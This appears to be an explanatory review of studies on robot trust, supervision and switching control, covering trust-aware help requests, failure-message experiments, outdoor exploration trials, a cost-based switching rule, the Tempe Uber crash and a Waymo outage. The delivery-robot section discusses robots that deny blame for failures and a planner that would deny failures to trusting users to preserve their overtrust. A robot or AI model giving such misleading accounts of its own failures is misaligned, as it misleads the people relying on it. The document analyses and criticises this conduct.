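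The researchers fitted the model to people's choices alone and compared its estimates with the trust ratings participants gave, on an 11-point scale, each time the robot cleared a shelf. The median estimated probability of high trust rose with the rating. The researchers call the estimates and ratings "isomorphic", which overstates the result because estimates for middling ratings varied widely and nobody gave a rating below 3.

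### One decision with numbers

The model's initial probability of high trust is 82%. If the first object is hard, the chance that the supervisor leaves the robot alone is 0.82 × 94% + 0.18 × 43% = 85%. Trying has an expected value of 0.85 × 1.25 = 1.06 points, slightly more than asking, so the robot tries.

If the robot fails on a hard object, the probability of high trust drops to 0.82 × 67% + 0.18 × 12% = 57%. At the next hard object, the chance that the supervisor won't interrupt is only 72%, so trying is worth 0.90 points and the robot asks for help instead. Each request on a hard object then raises the probability of high trust, to 63%, 68%, 72% and 75%. After four requests, the robot tries a hard object again. It would have needed eight requests if the first failure had been on an easy object.

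The researchers computed the best policy with a POMDP, which also accounts for how each action affects later trials. Under this policy, the robot never asks for help with easy objects, and it asks for help with hard ones unless the probability of high trust is above about 73%. The simple calculation for one object gives almost the same threshold, 72.5%, so planning further ahead hardly changed the rule.

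The printed formula for updating the belief treats an interruption exactly like a failure. It ignores that an interruption is also a sign that trust was already low. Under the model's probabilities, an interruption on the first hard object should lower the probability of high trust from 82% to 32% before any further change. As printed, the rule is close to "after a failure or an interruption, ask for help with the next few hard objects", which a simple counter could implement.

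### A narrow choice of baseline

As a baseline, the researchers designed a robot that ignored trust and used only the average rate of interruptions. People had interrupted 18.5% of attempts on hard objects, so trying was worth 1.02 points on average, slightly more than the 1 point for asking. The baseline robot therefore never asked for help. If people had interrupted slightly more than 20% of the time, it would have asked with every hard object. Always asking with hard objects also ignores trust, and by the researchers' figures it would earn almost the same score, but they did not test it.

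The researchers recruited 20 new participants and used data from 18. Each person worked with both robots, collecting 20 easy and 20 hard objects with each. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the baseline (p = 0.0007). The trust-aware robot also collected more objects by itself and prevented more interruptions. The researchers do not report how many participants did worse with it.

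The gain of 15 points is larger than the model implies. By the researchers' estimates, the baseline should average about 76 points, and even a robot that always tried and was never interrupted would average only about 81. One possible reason is that the estimates came from a robot that sometimes asked for help, and people may interrupt more when a robot never asks. Luck could also have contributed, because the robot failed at random and each failure scores 7 points less than a success, but the low p-value makes it unlikely that luck explains the whole difference.

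Participants also answered a trust questionnaire with a maximum score of about 79. The average was 44 before the experiment, 44.9 after working with the baseline robot and 50.7 after working with the trust-aware robot. The difference between the two robots was significant (p = 0.034). The higher trust may come from the robot's requests for help, or from people seeing fewer failures because it attempted fewer hard objects.

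### A supervisor with something else to do

Watching the robot is a greater burden for a supervisor who has other work. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024) gave participants a second task on an adjacent screen. While the robot worked, they had to keep a cursor inside a moving ball for a total of five seconds. Someone who took 6.25 seconds scored 80%, and participants aimed for at least 75%. The ball moved slowly in half the trials and at normal speed in the rest.

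Eleven students each completed 30 easy and 30 hard trials with the robot, and rated their trust from 0 to 10 after every one. The researchers modelled trust as a number that changes after each trial:

new trust = 0.92 × old trust + effect of the event

| Event on a hard object | Average rating afterwards | Effect in the equation | Predicted trust, starting from 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 7.36 | +0.78 | 7.22 |
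| Robot asks for help | 6.98 | +0.52 | 6.96 |
| Robot fails | 6.68 | −0.43 | 6.01 |
| Supervisor interrupts | 6.29 | −0.12 | 6.32 |

Mangalindan and Srivastava conclude from the positive effect of a request that asking can increase trust. However, the equation also removes 8% of the old trust, so a request raises trust only if it was below 0.52 ÷ 0.08 = 6.5. Most of the average ratings were higher than that, and at those levels a request roughly preserves trust.

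The second hidden quantity is engagement in the ball task, on a scale from 0 to 10. The model infers it from tracking scores, with an engagement of 8 corresponding to a score of about 80%. Only 19% of it carries over to the next trial, so engagement depends mostly on the current trial. It was higher with a slow ball. In most conditions it was also slightly higher when the robot asked for help, because the robot then waited and the supervisor could finish tracking before picking up the joystick, but this raised the tracking score by only about 2 percentage points. This measure also confuses effort with difficulty, because someone who concentrates fully on a fast ball may score lower than someone half-watching a slow one, and so be rated less engaged.

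On hard objects, the probability that the supervisor leaves the robot alone is:

S(0.20 × trust + 0.40 × engagement − 2.7)

S is again the logistic function. The chance of an interruption is therefore highest when both values are low:

| Trust | Engagement | Chance of interrupting on a hard object |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 13% |
| 4 | 8 | 21% |
| 7 | 5 | 33% |
| 4 | 5 | 48% |

On easy objects, the chance is about 1% in all four cases. A point of engagement has twice the weight of a point of trust, but this doesn't show that distraction from the ball causes interruptions. A supervisor who suspects the robot is about to fail will look away from the ball to watch the robot, so low engagement may be an early sign of an interruption she is already considering. Mangalindan and Srivastava suggest that engagement could serve as a measure of trust.

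People interrupted 9.5% of the time in this experiment, compared with 17.3% in an earlier one without the ball task. If this second task caused the difference, then when a busy supervisor doesn't interrupt, it is weaker evidence that she trusts the robot.

### Looking five trials ahead

The controller uses model predictive control, the method Saeidi and Wang used to correct people's choices of mode. Before each trial, it compares plans for when the robot should try the task itself and when it should ask for help, based on each plan's expected score over this trial and the next four.

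Suppose the object is hard, trust is 4 and engagement is 8. The supervisor has a 79% chance of leaving the robot alone, so trying is worth 0.79 × 1.25 = 0.98 points and asking is worth 1. The controller also accounts for how each choice affects later trials. Asking would bring trust to 0.92 × 4 + 0.52 = 4.20, while trying would bring it to 4.03 on average across success, failure and interruption. If half the later objects are hard, the extra trust is worth only about 0.01 points over the next four trials, so it adds less to the case for asking than the immediate scores do.

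In the resulting policy, the robot tries every easy object. With hard objects, it always asks for help if engagement is below 5. Above that, it asks only when trust is low, and the better the supervisor is doing at the ball task, the lower her trust has to be before it asks. The 80% rule nearly reproduces this too, since at an engagement of 5, trying would be worthwhile only if trust were above 10, the top of the rating scale.

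Mangalindan and Srivastava tested the controller on five new participants. The robot estimated each person's trust and engagement from their interruptions and tracking scores, without using trust ratings. The baseline robot always tried to collect objects without asking for help. Each person completed 30 trials with each robot. The median score, which combined both tasks, was 65.75 with the controller and 57 with the baseline. Participants interrupted the robot 16 times in total with the controller and 23 times with the baseline.

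The controller did better for "most participants", so at least one of the five did no better with it. The researchers report no significance test. The medians differ by 8.75 points, little more than the 7-point difference between one success and one random failure. Interruptions were also likely to fall somewhat, because nobody can interrupt a robot that has already asked for help. Whether the supervisor had less to do depends on the total number of requests and interruptions.

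### Robots that explain their failures

In 2025, the group turned to what a robot should tell people after it fails. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, participants played a hospital worker who counted medicines, represented by coloured shapes, and sent them to patients' rooms. Before each delivery, they chose whether to let the robot go by itself or steer it there. Easy deliveries went to one room and hard ones to several, but the robot succeeded 75% of the time with both.

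The researchers recruited 19 people online and used the data from 16, who each made 60 deliveries. Whenever the robot failed, it gave one of four types of message:

- **Short explanation.** The robot names the cause, such as mixing up the room numbers.
- **Long explanation.** It describes the cause in detail and says what people have done, or are doing, to fix it.
- **Apology and promise.** It apologizes and promises not to make the same mistake again.
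- **Denial.** It says it made no mistake and blames wrong room information or an absent recipient.

As in the first object-collection study, the model has a hidden trust state that is either high or low. With high trust, people sent the robot alone on 100% of easy deliveries and 91% of hard ones. With low trust, the figures were 51% and 46%. The probability that trust started low was 94%. The researchers attribute the low starting trust partly to failures during practice.

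| What happened | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 100% | 21% |
| Robot fails, short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Robot fails, long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Robot fails, apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Robot fails, denial | 88% | 0% |
| Person steers the robot | 14% | 0% |

Of the messages, long explanations were best at restoring trust and denials were best at preserving it, but a successful delivery restored trust twice as often as a long explanation. The differences between messages are also uncertain, because sixteen people making 60 deliveries each could see at most about 240 failures, or 60 for each type of message. A gap as small as the one between denial and a short explanation could easily be chance. Every failure came with a message, so the experiment doesn't show whether any message worked better than none.

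The last row may reflect habit more than trust. The model estimates trust from people's choices, so someone who starts steering and continues will look like someone whose trust has fallen sharply. While steering, the person also gets no new evidence of how the robot performs by itself, which is the problem Lee and See described.

### When denial works

Judged by the scoring, the robot did not deserve the high trust that these messages protected. A successful autonomous delivery earned 50 points and a failed one lost 100, so at a 75% success rate, sending the robot earned 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points on average. Steering it always earned 30. The robot would have needed a success rate of about 87% to make sending it the better choice. The researchers had told people to maximize their score, although some may have accepted a lower one to avoid the work of steering. By the standard of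 score, a denial that preserved this overtrust kept people making the worse choice.

The other messages could mislead too. One long explanation given to participants included "A staff member has cleaned the lens, so this won't happen again", but the robot's success rate stayed at 75%. A detailed account of a repair is a good reason to trust the robot again only if the repair has made failure less likely.

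The researchers advise against having the robot deny blame when it is at fault, but see no ethical problem with a truthful denial. A truthful denial can still mislead someone who is deciding whether to send the robot, because if the hospital's room information is often wrong, deliveries will keep failing whoever is to blame. She needs to know whether steering the robot herself would avoid the problem. She might be able to correct a wrong room number on the way, but steering would not help if the patient were absent.

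With the probabilities above, a planner that maximized trust would deny a failure rather than explain it at length whenever the current chance of high trust was above 42%. The robot would therefore give long explanations mainly to people who already distrusted it, and deny its failures to those who trusted it and most needed a warning. To prevent this, designers could have the robot report the cause recorded in its fault log and let the planner choose only how much detail to give.

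Denial may also have drawbacks that this experiment could not detect. Each trial introduced a robot with a new name, and no robot gave more than one type of message, so people had little chance to catch the same robot making repeated false excuses. *Would You Trust Me Now?*, a laboratory study of apology, denial and compensation by Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, found that denial caused the most discomfort, whether the robot had shown a lack of competence or a lack of integrity. People may keep using a robot that denies its mistakes even if they dislike working with it.

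The delivery researchers planned to test a policy for managing trust, but no results seem to have appeared by October 2026. They intended to estimate trust in real time and to assess both trust and overall collaboration. Under the scoring used in 2025, these goals conflict because a policy that raised trust would lead people to send the robot more often, which would lower their scores unless the robot also became more reliable.

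## Switching without a trust estimate: a field trial and a cost-based rule

A robot can decide when to involve a supervisor without estimating her trust. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploring robot trained to request help when help is likely to speed it up. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) presents Flip-Team, a rule that weighs the cost of each handover against what the handover would save. Blending human and software control can also work without a trust estimate. In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026), the software gains control as its confidence about which object the operator wants rises.

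### How much a supervisor adds

Jiang's group works at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. A CSIRO-led team tied for the top score in the Subterranean Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Robots had to explore tunnels and caves and find objects such as backpacks, drills and dummies representing survivors. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) studied 16 missions with the team's robots to measure what the supervisor contributes.

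Four of these were one-hour cave missions that the team had already completed. The operator had steered by hand for less than nine minutes in total, mostly to send robots to new areas. Because there was so little manual steering, the researchers ran 12 more missions, each lasting half an hour, at a test site with three course layouts. In six missions, an expert could redirect or steer the robots at any time. In the other six, he could only confirm the objects the robots found. Safety staff followed every robot and could trigger an emergency stop.

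| Total over six missions | Supervised | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered (m²) | 17,714 | 15,937 |
| Distance travelled (m) | 9,455 | 8,324 |
| Safety-related events | 2 | 3 |

Most of the difference in objects found comes from one pair of missions, in which an added obstacle narrowed a passage. The autonomous robots got stuck there and found 7 of 16 objects, while the supervised robots found 14. In the other five pairs, the supervised teams found 76 objects and the autonomous ones 72. (The mission records add up to 79 autonomous finds. The reported total of 81 apparently includes two objects identified after time ran out.) In the last pair, both teams found everything and the autonomous robots finished four minutes sooner.

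The supervisor therefore made little difference in most missions but a large difference in one. A good switching rule would call on him only at that narrow passage. There were only five safety events, too few to show which arrangement was safer.

Operators also reported significantly higher mental demand, time pressure and effort when they could intervene than when they could only watch. They took longer to look at a robot's detection too, averaging 1 minute 43 seconds when they could intervene and 1 minute 8 seconds when they could not. Part of this gap in time may come from the order of the missions. Each operator supervised a course first and then watched the robots explore the same course, so he had already seen many of the objects.

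Robinson and colleagues tested only two operators, each with experience of about 100 missions. One said he felt a stronger urge to intervene because he was in a bad mood. The other recalled an earlier cave run in which operators took over because they lacked confidence in the robots, then rolled them over and damaged them.

Watching the autonomous missions increased the operators' trust and made them less inclined to intervene in future. Lee and See noted that people in manual control miss evidence about how the automation performs, and the experiment gave the operators that evidence.

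### Two predictions

Jiang and colleagues' robot asks for help mostly when it is unlikely to make progress alone, and more often when a person is likely to get it moving. The trust-aware object-collection policy did not account for whether help would work, since it gave every request the same 1 point.

Human help does not always work. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, a study by the same group, novices intervened poorly. The 27 participants watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels and could place one waypoint in each. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than more experienced people did. Most participants preferred the robot to ask for help, and this preference was strongest among novices.

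The new policy is a neural network. Its inputs cover the last 100 time steps and include the robot's speed, the area it has explored, the time since its last request and a map of nearby obstacles. The network condenses these inputs into a summary, from which it calculates:

- how much progress the robot will make without help, from 0 to 1
- how much progress will follow if a person helps, from 0 to 1
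- the total future reward to expect from continuing alone, and from asking.

The robot takes whichever action has the higher expected reward. The two progress predictions affect this choice only indirectly, because training the network to produce them forces its summary to contain information useful for the decision.

The researchers worked out the correct predictions afterwards from the logs. For progress with help, they used the growth in explored area after an intervention. For progress without help, they left out periods when the robot was following a person's waypoint.

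### Learning from logged episodes

The researchers trained the network on 134 logged simulator episodes, which they divided into more than 99,000 sequences. The episodes drew on the 27-person study, which could supply at most 108 interventions, so the researchers added artificial ones from a model of where novices and experts place waypoints.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Robot explores new ground in a time step | 1 |
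| Robot explores nothing new | −1 |
| Robot asks, a person helps, progress follows | 6 to 11 |
| Robot asks, a person helps, no progress follows | −1 |
| Robot asks, nobody helps, robot makes progress anyway | −1 |
| Robot asks, nobody helps, robot stays stuck | 1 |

The reward for successful help is 1 + 10 × S(increase in explored area), where S is the logistic function from OPTIMo. Even a tiny increase gives a reward of about 6, and an increase of 2 gives 9.8.

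For each logged moment, the software adds the rewards from the next few steps to the network's estimate of the rewards after that, then adjusts the network towards the total. Because the robot tries nothing new during this training, the network could greatly overrate requests in situations where the logs contain hardly any, and no new experience would correct the mistake. The researchers therefore used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimates for actions that are rare in the logs.

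The reward doesn't penalize using the supervisor's time, and it gives at least 6 points for help followed by progress, even if the robot would have made the same progress alone. A policy could therefore earn points by asking for help it doesn't need. To check that help made a difference, the researchers replayed 40 randomly chosen situations with and without it. The robot explored 7.7 m² more with help, so the problem may be small in practice, but a fixed penalty for each request would address it directly.

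### Simpler rules for asking

The researchers compared the learned policy with three simpler rules:

- **Threshold.** The robot asks if it moves less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds, or explores nothing new for 10 seconds.
- **Two scores.** The robot asks if its predicted progress is below 0.2 without help and above 0.2 with help.
- **LinUCB.** This standard method estimates the immediate reward of each action from the same observations and ignores later consequences.

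They tested all of these in simulation, where artificial supervisors answered every request immediately. They also tested a version of the learned policy without the two progress predictions.

| Rule | Area with expert help (m²) | Area with novice help (m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 199 | 190 |
| Two scores | 219 | 205 |
| LinUCB | 224 | 206 |
| Learned policy without the predictions | 220 | 199 |
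| Full learned policy | 232 | 217 |

The full policy performed best, but the threshold rule was a weak baseline. The two-score rule achieved almost 60% of the full policy's gain over the threshold rule. With novice help, the two-score rule also explored more than the learned policy did without the predictions. Predicting progress therefore accounts for much of the benefit, and learning the long-term value of each action adds more when the policy also has the predictions.

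### The outdoor trial

The policy then ran on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. Twenty people each supervised it outdoors for three 10-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with threshold alerts and one with learned alerts. They could guide the robot by placing waypoints, and at the same time they had to check pictures of objects it had detected.

| Average per session | No alerts | Threshold | Learned | p-value |
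|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explored area (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 | < 0.001 |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 | 0.042 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% | 0.048 |
| Recovery time (seconds) | – | 14.0 | 11.0 | 0.056 |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 | < 0.001 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 | 0.331 |

With learned alerts, the robot explored significantly more than in either other condition, and participants reported significantly less workload. They said the alerts helped most while they were checking objects, because they did not have to watch the robot all the time. The same person was available in every session, so the differences come from how the robot called on her. This makes the results stronger evidence for a switching rule than most of the experiments on trust.

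Multiplying the averages gives about eight successful alerts per session with the threshold rule and seven with the learned policy. Unsuccessful alerts fell from about nine to four. These figures are rough, but the learned policy seems to have mainly avoided unsuccessful requests. If so, the extra 82 m² would have to come from better timing or fewer distractions, since successful alerts did not increase.

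Trust did not differ significantly between the sessions. The average was highest with threshold alerts, perhaps because people could see why the robot had alerted them when it had visibly stopped. A sample of 20 could miss a modest difference. Still, a designer who chose the alert rule by average trust would have picked threshold alerts, even though the robot explored 82 m² less with them.

Jiang and colleagues do not report whether collisions, falls, emergency stops or injuries occurred in any condition, so their results don't show whether fewer requests made the robot less safe. Spot's planner avoids obstacles, but the learned policy does not monitor safety. The policy's reward counts only explored ground, so a robot still making progress on a dangerous slope would receive 1 point per step, giving the policy little incentive to request help.

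Most participants were novices, and all worked at one site. The trial also left out the two-score rule and LinUCB, which had both come much closer to the learned policy in simulation. The learned policy's advantage over a good simple rule may therefore be smaller than its advantage over the threshold rule.

### Control as part of the state

Jiang and colleagues learned from data when a request is worth making. Banik and Hovakimyan calculate this from the costs of each party's control and of switching between the parties. Their mathematics comes from models of security contests in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of a system, but in Flip-Team the person and the machine share a goal. Banik and Hovakimyan's earlier *Flip Co-op* (2025) applied the approach to a simulated vehicle following a path, and also covered people whose goals differ partly from the machine's.

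An ordinary model of a flying robot might describe its state by height and speed. Flip-Team adds who is in control, the human or the autonomous controller. At each time step, each party can either do nothing or act to change control:

- If the person is in control, control passes to the machine only when both act.
- If the machine is in control and both act, control passes to the person.
- If the machine is in control and only the person acts, she takes over with probability *p*.

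Banik and Hovakimyan call *p* the override propensity. It stands for how likely the supervisor is to step in without a request.

The total cost includes the running cost of whoever is in control, which depends on how far the robot is from its target. Each attempt to switch control adds *h* if the person makes it and *a* if the machine does. The cost *h* can represent mental effort or the risk of a clumsy transition.

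### When to wait and when to ask

Suppose the machine is in control, and let *D* be the future cost that human control would save. There are three sensible options:

- Leaving the machine in control saves nothing.
- Leaving the person to take over unasked saves *pD* − *h* on average, because the attempt always costs *h* but works only with probability *p*.
- Asking her to take over saves *D* − *h* − *a*, because both parties act and the handover is certain.

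An unasked takeover is worthwhile if *pD* is greater than *h*, which means *D* must be greater than *h*/*p*. It is better than asking if *pD* − *h* is greater than *D* − *h* − *a*, which means *D* must be less than *a*/(1 − *p*). Some value of *D* can satisfy both conditions only if:

*h*/*p* ≤ *a*/(1 − *p*)

*h*(1 − *p*) ≤ *ap*

*p* ≥ *h*/(*h* + *a*)

In their test, Banik and Hovakimyan set *h* to 0.3 and *a* to 0.2, so the threshold is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. The savings below use the same costs with three invented values of *D*.

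| *D* | Unasked takeover, *p* = 0.7 | Unasked takeover, *p* = 0.3 | Robot asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.02 | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.26 | −0.06 | 0.30 |

If the supervisor's *p* is 0.7, the robot should carry on when *D* is 0.4, wait for her to step in at 0.6, and ask at 0.8. If her *p* is 0.3, waiting is never the best option, and the robot should ask at both 0.6 and 0.8.

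Banik and Hovakimyan describe the threshold as the lowest *p* at which human intervention is worth its cost. The table shows that this holds only for unasked takeovers, since a request can still be worthwhile when *p* is far lower. Their explanation of the switching rule also overlooks requests. It leaves the machine in control whenever *D* is below *h*/*p*, which is 1.0 for a supervisor with a *p* of 0.3, so the robot would miss the worthwhile requests at *D* = 0.6 and 0.8. Comparing all three options directly would correct this.

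The switching costs are also less realistic than they appear. The model multiplies *h* and *a* by the squared distance from the target state, which combines height and speed. For a hovering robot, the person's cost of taking over is 1.2 when the robot is 2 metres from its target height and 0.003 when it is 10 centimetres away. This scaling may suit the risk of a rough handover, but a supervisor who has to drop another task loses about the same amount of attention in both cases.

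### A three-second descent

Banik and Hovakimyan tested Flip-Team on a simulated quadrotor descending to a target height. A second automatic controller stood in for the human, tuned to correct errors faster but at a higher running cost. They set its override propensity in advance to 0.3 at the start, 0.7 during the main part of the descent and 0.4 near the end.

| Rule | Total cost | Changes of control | Time under "human" control |
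|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Always human | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Always autonomous | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Switch on tracking error | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

Flip-Team's cost was 6% lower than that of constant human control and 11% lower than that of constant autonomous control. The paper's conclusion gives reductions of 35% and 47%, but the lower figures are the ones to use because they follow from the reported costs.

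The descent lasts three seconds (30 steps of 0.1 seconds). An average of 1.8 changes of control in that time is plausible for two computer controllers, but hardly for a person.

The reported plan also conflicts with the threshold. During the first nine steps, *p* is only 0.3, yet the plan has the human repeatedly trying to take over without a request from the machine. According to the derivation above, an unrequested takeover can't be the best choice at that point.

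Switching on tracking error gave the human control whenever the error exceeded 1 and returned it when the error fell below 1. Banik and Hovakimyan attribute its high cost to unnecessary switches, but it switched about half as often as Flip-Team. The timing of the switches may matter more, because this rule triggers takeover attempts when the robot is far from its target. Attempts have the highest cost then, and 70% of unasked attempts would fail at the start of the descent.

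The result is reasonable evidence against switching on error alone. It doesn't show that knowing *p* helps, because the tracking-error rule leaves out both *p* and switching costs. A better test would include a rule that accounts for switching costs but keeps *p* constant.

### What a trust estimate could add

In Jiang and colleagues' system, trust might help predict whether a supervisor will respond to a request. With the learned policy, 37% of alerts did not lead to an intervention followed by progress. The researchers do not separate alerts that people ignored from interventions that failed. If people ignored many alerts, it could be worth estimating how much they trusted the alerts and how busy they were. If people responded but placed poor waypoints, estimating their skill would be more useful. In simulation, the same policy explored 232 m² with expert help and 217 m² with novice help.

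For Flip-Team, trust could help to estimate *p*, which the researchers say trust influences, along with mental workload and the importance of the task. They leave a changing model of trust for future work and propose estimating *p* from past overrides:

new estimate = λ × old estimate + (1 − λ) × (1 if the person overrides, otherwise 0)

With λ (lambda) at 0.9, one override raises an estimate of 0.3 to only 0.37. A trust model such as OPTIMo could react sooner, because it can predict from a robot's failure that the supervisor is likely to intervene. But the software could also count overrides after failures separately, so to be worth using, the trust model would have to predict overrides better than those counts do.

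The proposed formula has another problem, which a trust estimate would not solve. In the switching rule, *p* is the chance that the person takes over when she should, but the formula counts how often she takes over across all steps. If a takeover is needed in 10% of steps and she always provides it, the correct *p* is 100% but the estimate settles around 10%. The robot would then send her requests she never needs.

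Even a perfect trust estimate would not settle when the robot should ask for help. The object-collection robot asks for help with hard objects when trust is low, to avoid an interruption. If low trust also raises *p* in Flip-Team, the robot there has less reason to ask the same supervisor, because requests carry an extra cost and she will probably take over anyway. The rules differ because their designers scored interruptions and requests differently. To choose between them, a designer would need to know whether an unexpected takeover or an extra request burdens a real supervisor more.

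## Supervisors who trust too much or answer late

A supervisor has to be ready to act, whether she takes over unasked or answers a request, and few of the switching experiments tested what happens when she isn't. Better evidence comes from an evacuation experiment, a fatal crash and a power cut that stranded driverless taxis. The systems involved all relied on people in ways that a trust-based system would too, although none of them used an estimate of trust to switch control.

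### Following a robot that has just failed

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people would follow a robot out of a building that seemed to be on fire. The robot first guided each of the 26 participants to a destination in a calm task, and it guided half of them badly. Minutes later, the researchers set off artificial smoke and fire alarms, and participants had to choose whether to follow the robot's directions.

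All 26 people followed the robot, including the 13 who had just watched it fail. Because only 13 people had seen the failure, the true share who would follow a failed robot could still be as low as about 80%. In further exploratory tests, the robot failed in other ways. Even when it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people did not leave the way they had come in.

The emergency seems to be why people followed the robot. Computerworld (2016) reports that when the researchers removed the emergency, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. A trust model fitted to calm, routine work would lower its estimate of trust after the robot's bad guidance and predict that some people would refuse to follow. That prediction would have been wrong in the emergency, when every participant followed the robot.

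The result is stronger evidence that people will rely on a robot than that they trust it. Volunteers in an experiment may assume that the smoke is harmless, or they may follow the only directions available because they have no time to think.

The researchers wanted to learn whether people would trust rescue robots at all. Co-author Alan Wagner said afterwards that a more important question might be how to stop people trusting them too much (World Economic Forum, *Would you trust a robot to save your life?*, 2016). In *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (2024), Wagner still concluded that people tend to overtrust robots during evacuations, but he was summarizing his own line of work, so this is not an independent replication.

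### The crash in Tempe

In March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 71 km/h, with one operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

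| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected the pedestrian | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and labels her a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Labels her "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
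| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle in the car's path, can no longer steer around her, and suppresses braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The software had tracked the pedestrian for more than five seconds without detecting that she was crossing. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

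Uber's engineers designed the software to suppress braking for one second because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay applied if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up too abruptly. During that second, the software could recheck the hazard or the operator could take over, but the software did not alert her that the delay had begun.

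After the wait, the software braked if it could still prevent the collision within its permitted braking limit. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, without braking hard to make the impact less severe. The design therefore left the worst emergencies to the operator but didn't alert her until after the wait.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

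### What the operator was doing

Uber instructed the operator to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards where she had put the phone 34% of the time. In roughly the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times, once for 6.9 seconds. On her first lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road.

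The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking. This is probably slightly too low, because the calculation subtracts the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time left before impact. A car braking steadily to a halt covers only half the distance it would have covered at full speed in the same time, so the operator would have had up to a second more.

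About 19 minutes before the crash, the car warned the operator that its automation was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. If the software had alerted her when it first detected the pedestrian, and she had responded as quickly, she would have had 2.6 seconds left, enough to stop. An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have come too late for a 3-second response.

One response to a routine warning is too little evidence to base a design on, and alerting the operator earlier has a drawback. At 5.6 seconds before impact, the software had classified the pedestrian as a vehicle outside the car's path. If the car sounded an alarm for every such object, its operator would probably learn to ignore it.

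The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing cause. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one about five months earlier. It had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. In the checks it did make between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy.

### High trust and low readiness

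A trust estimate would probably have been high just before the Uber crash. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes since the last disengagement, and in the OPTIMo model, the weights fitted to one drone supervisor raise trust from 0 to 1 in about eight minutes of perfect performance. Those weights come from a different person and task, but any estimate that rises while the robot performs well would also have risen during those 19 minutes.

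The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting a machine's failures when the failures are rare. A long run of good performance can therefore raise a supervisor's trust while making the supervisor less likely to notice the next mistake. The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode.

Nobody measured how much the supervisor trusted the car. She may have trusted it, or she may have been bored, but for a switching rule this matters less than where she was looking. If her trust was high, a rule that leaves the robot in control at high trust would have left the car in control, while a rule that calls the person in at high trust would have called someone who was watching television.

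Uber later addressed readiness directly by putting a second person back in the car and installing a camera system that alerts the operator, and notifies a supervisor, when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. Uber also stopped suppressing emergency braking and kept Volvo's system switched on. The camera measures attention without a model of trust, but an operator can look at the road while thinking about something else.

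### Asking a remote agent

A driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat to take over, so when its software is uncertain, it can send a question to a person in a distant office. Waymo, the largest US operator, calls this remote assistance. The agent may answer a question about the scene or suggest a path, much as the Clemson supervisor drew waypoints, and the car's software can accept or reject the advice. The software still controls the steering and brakes, so a late answer should not cause a collision, though it can leave the car stopped in the road.

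On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human agent that it is safe to proceed. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It acknowledges that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests, which created a backlog, delayed some responses and added to the congestion.

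So the surge did delay cars, by the company's own account. The city's figures show what the stoppages did. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, published by the county transportation authority, reports on a public hearing held in March 2026:

- More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes.
- People had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times.
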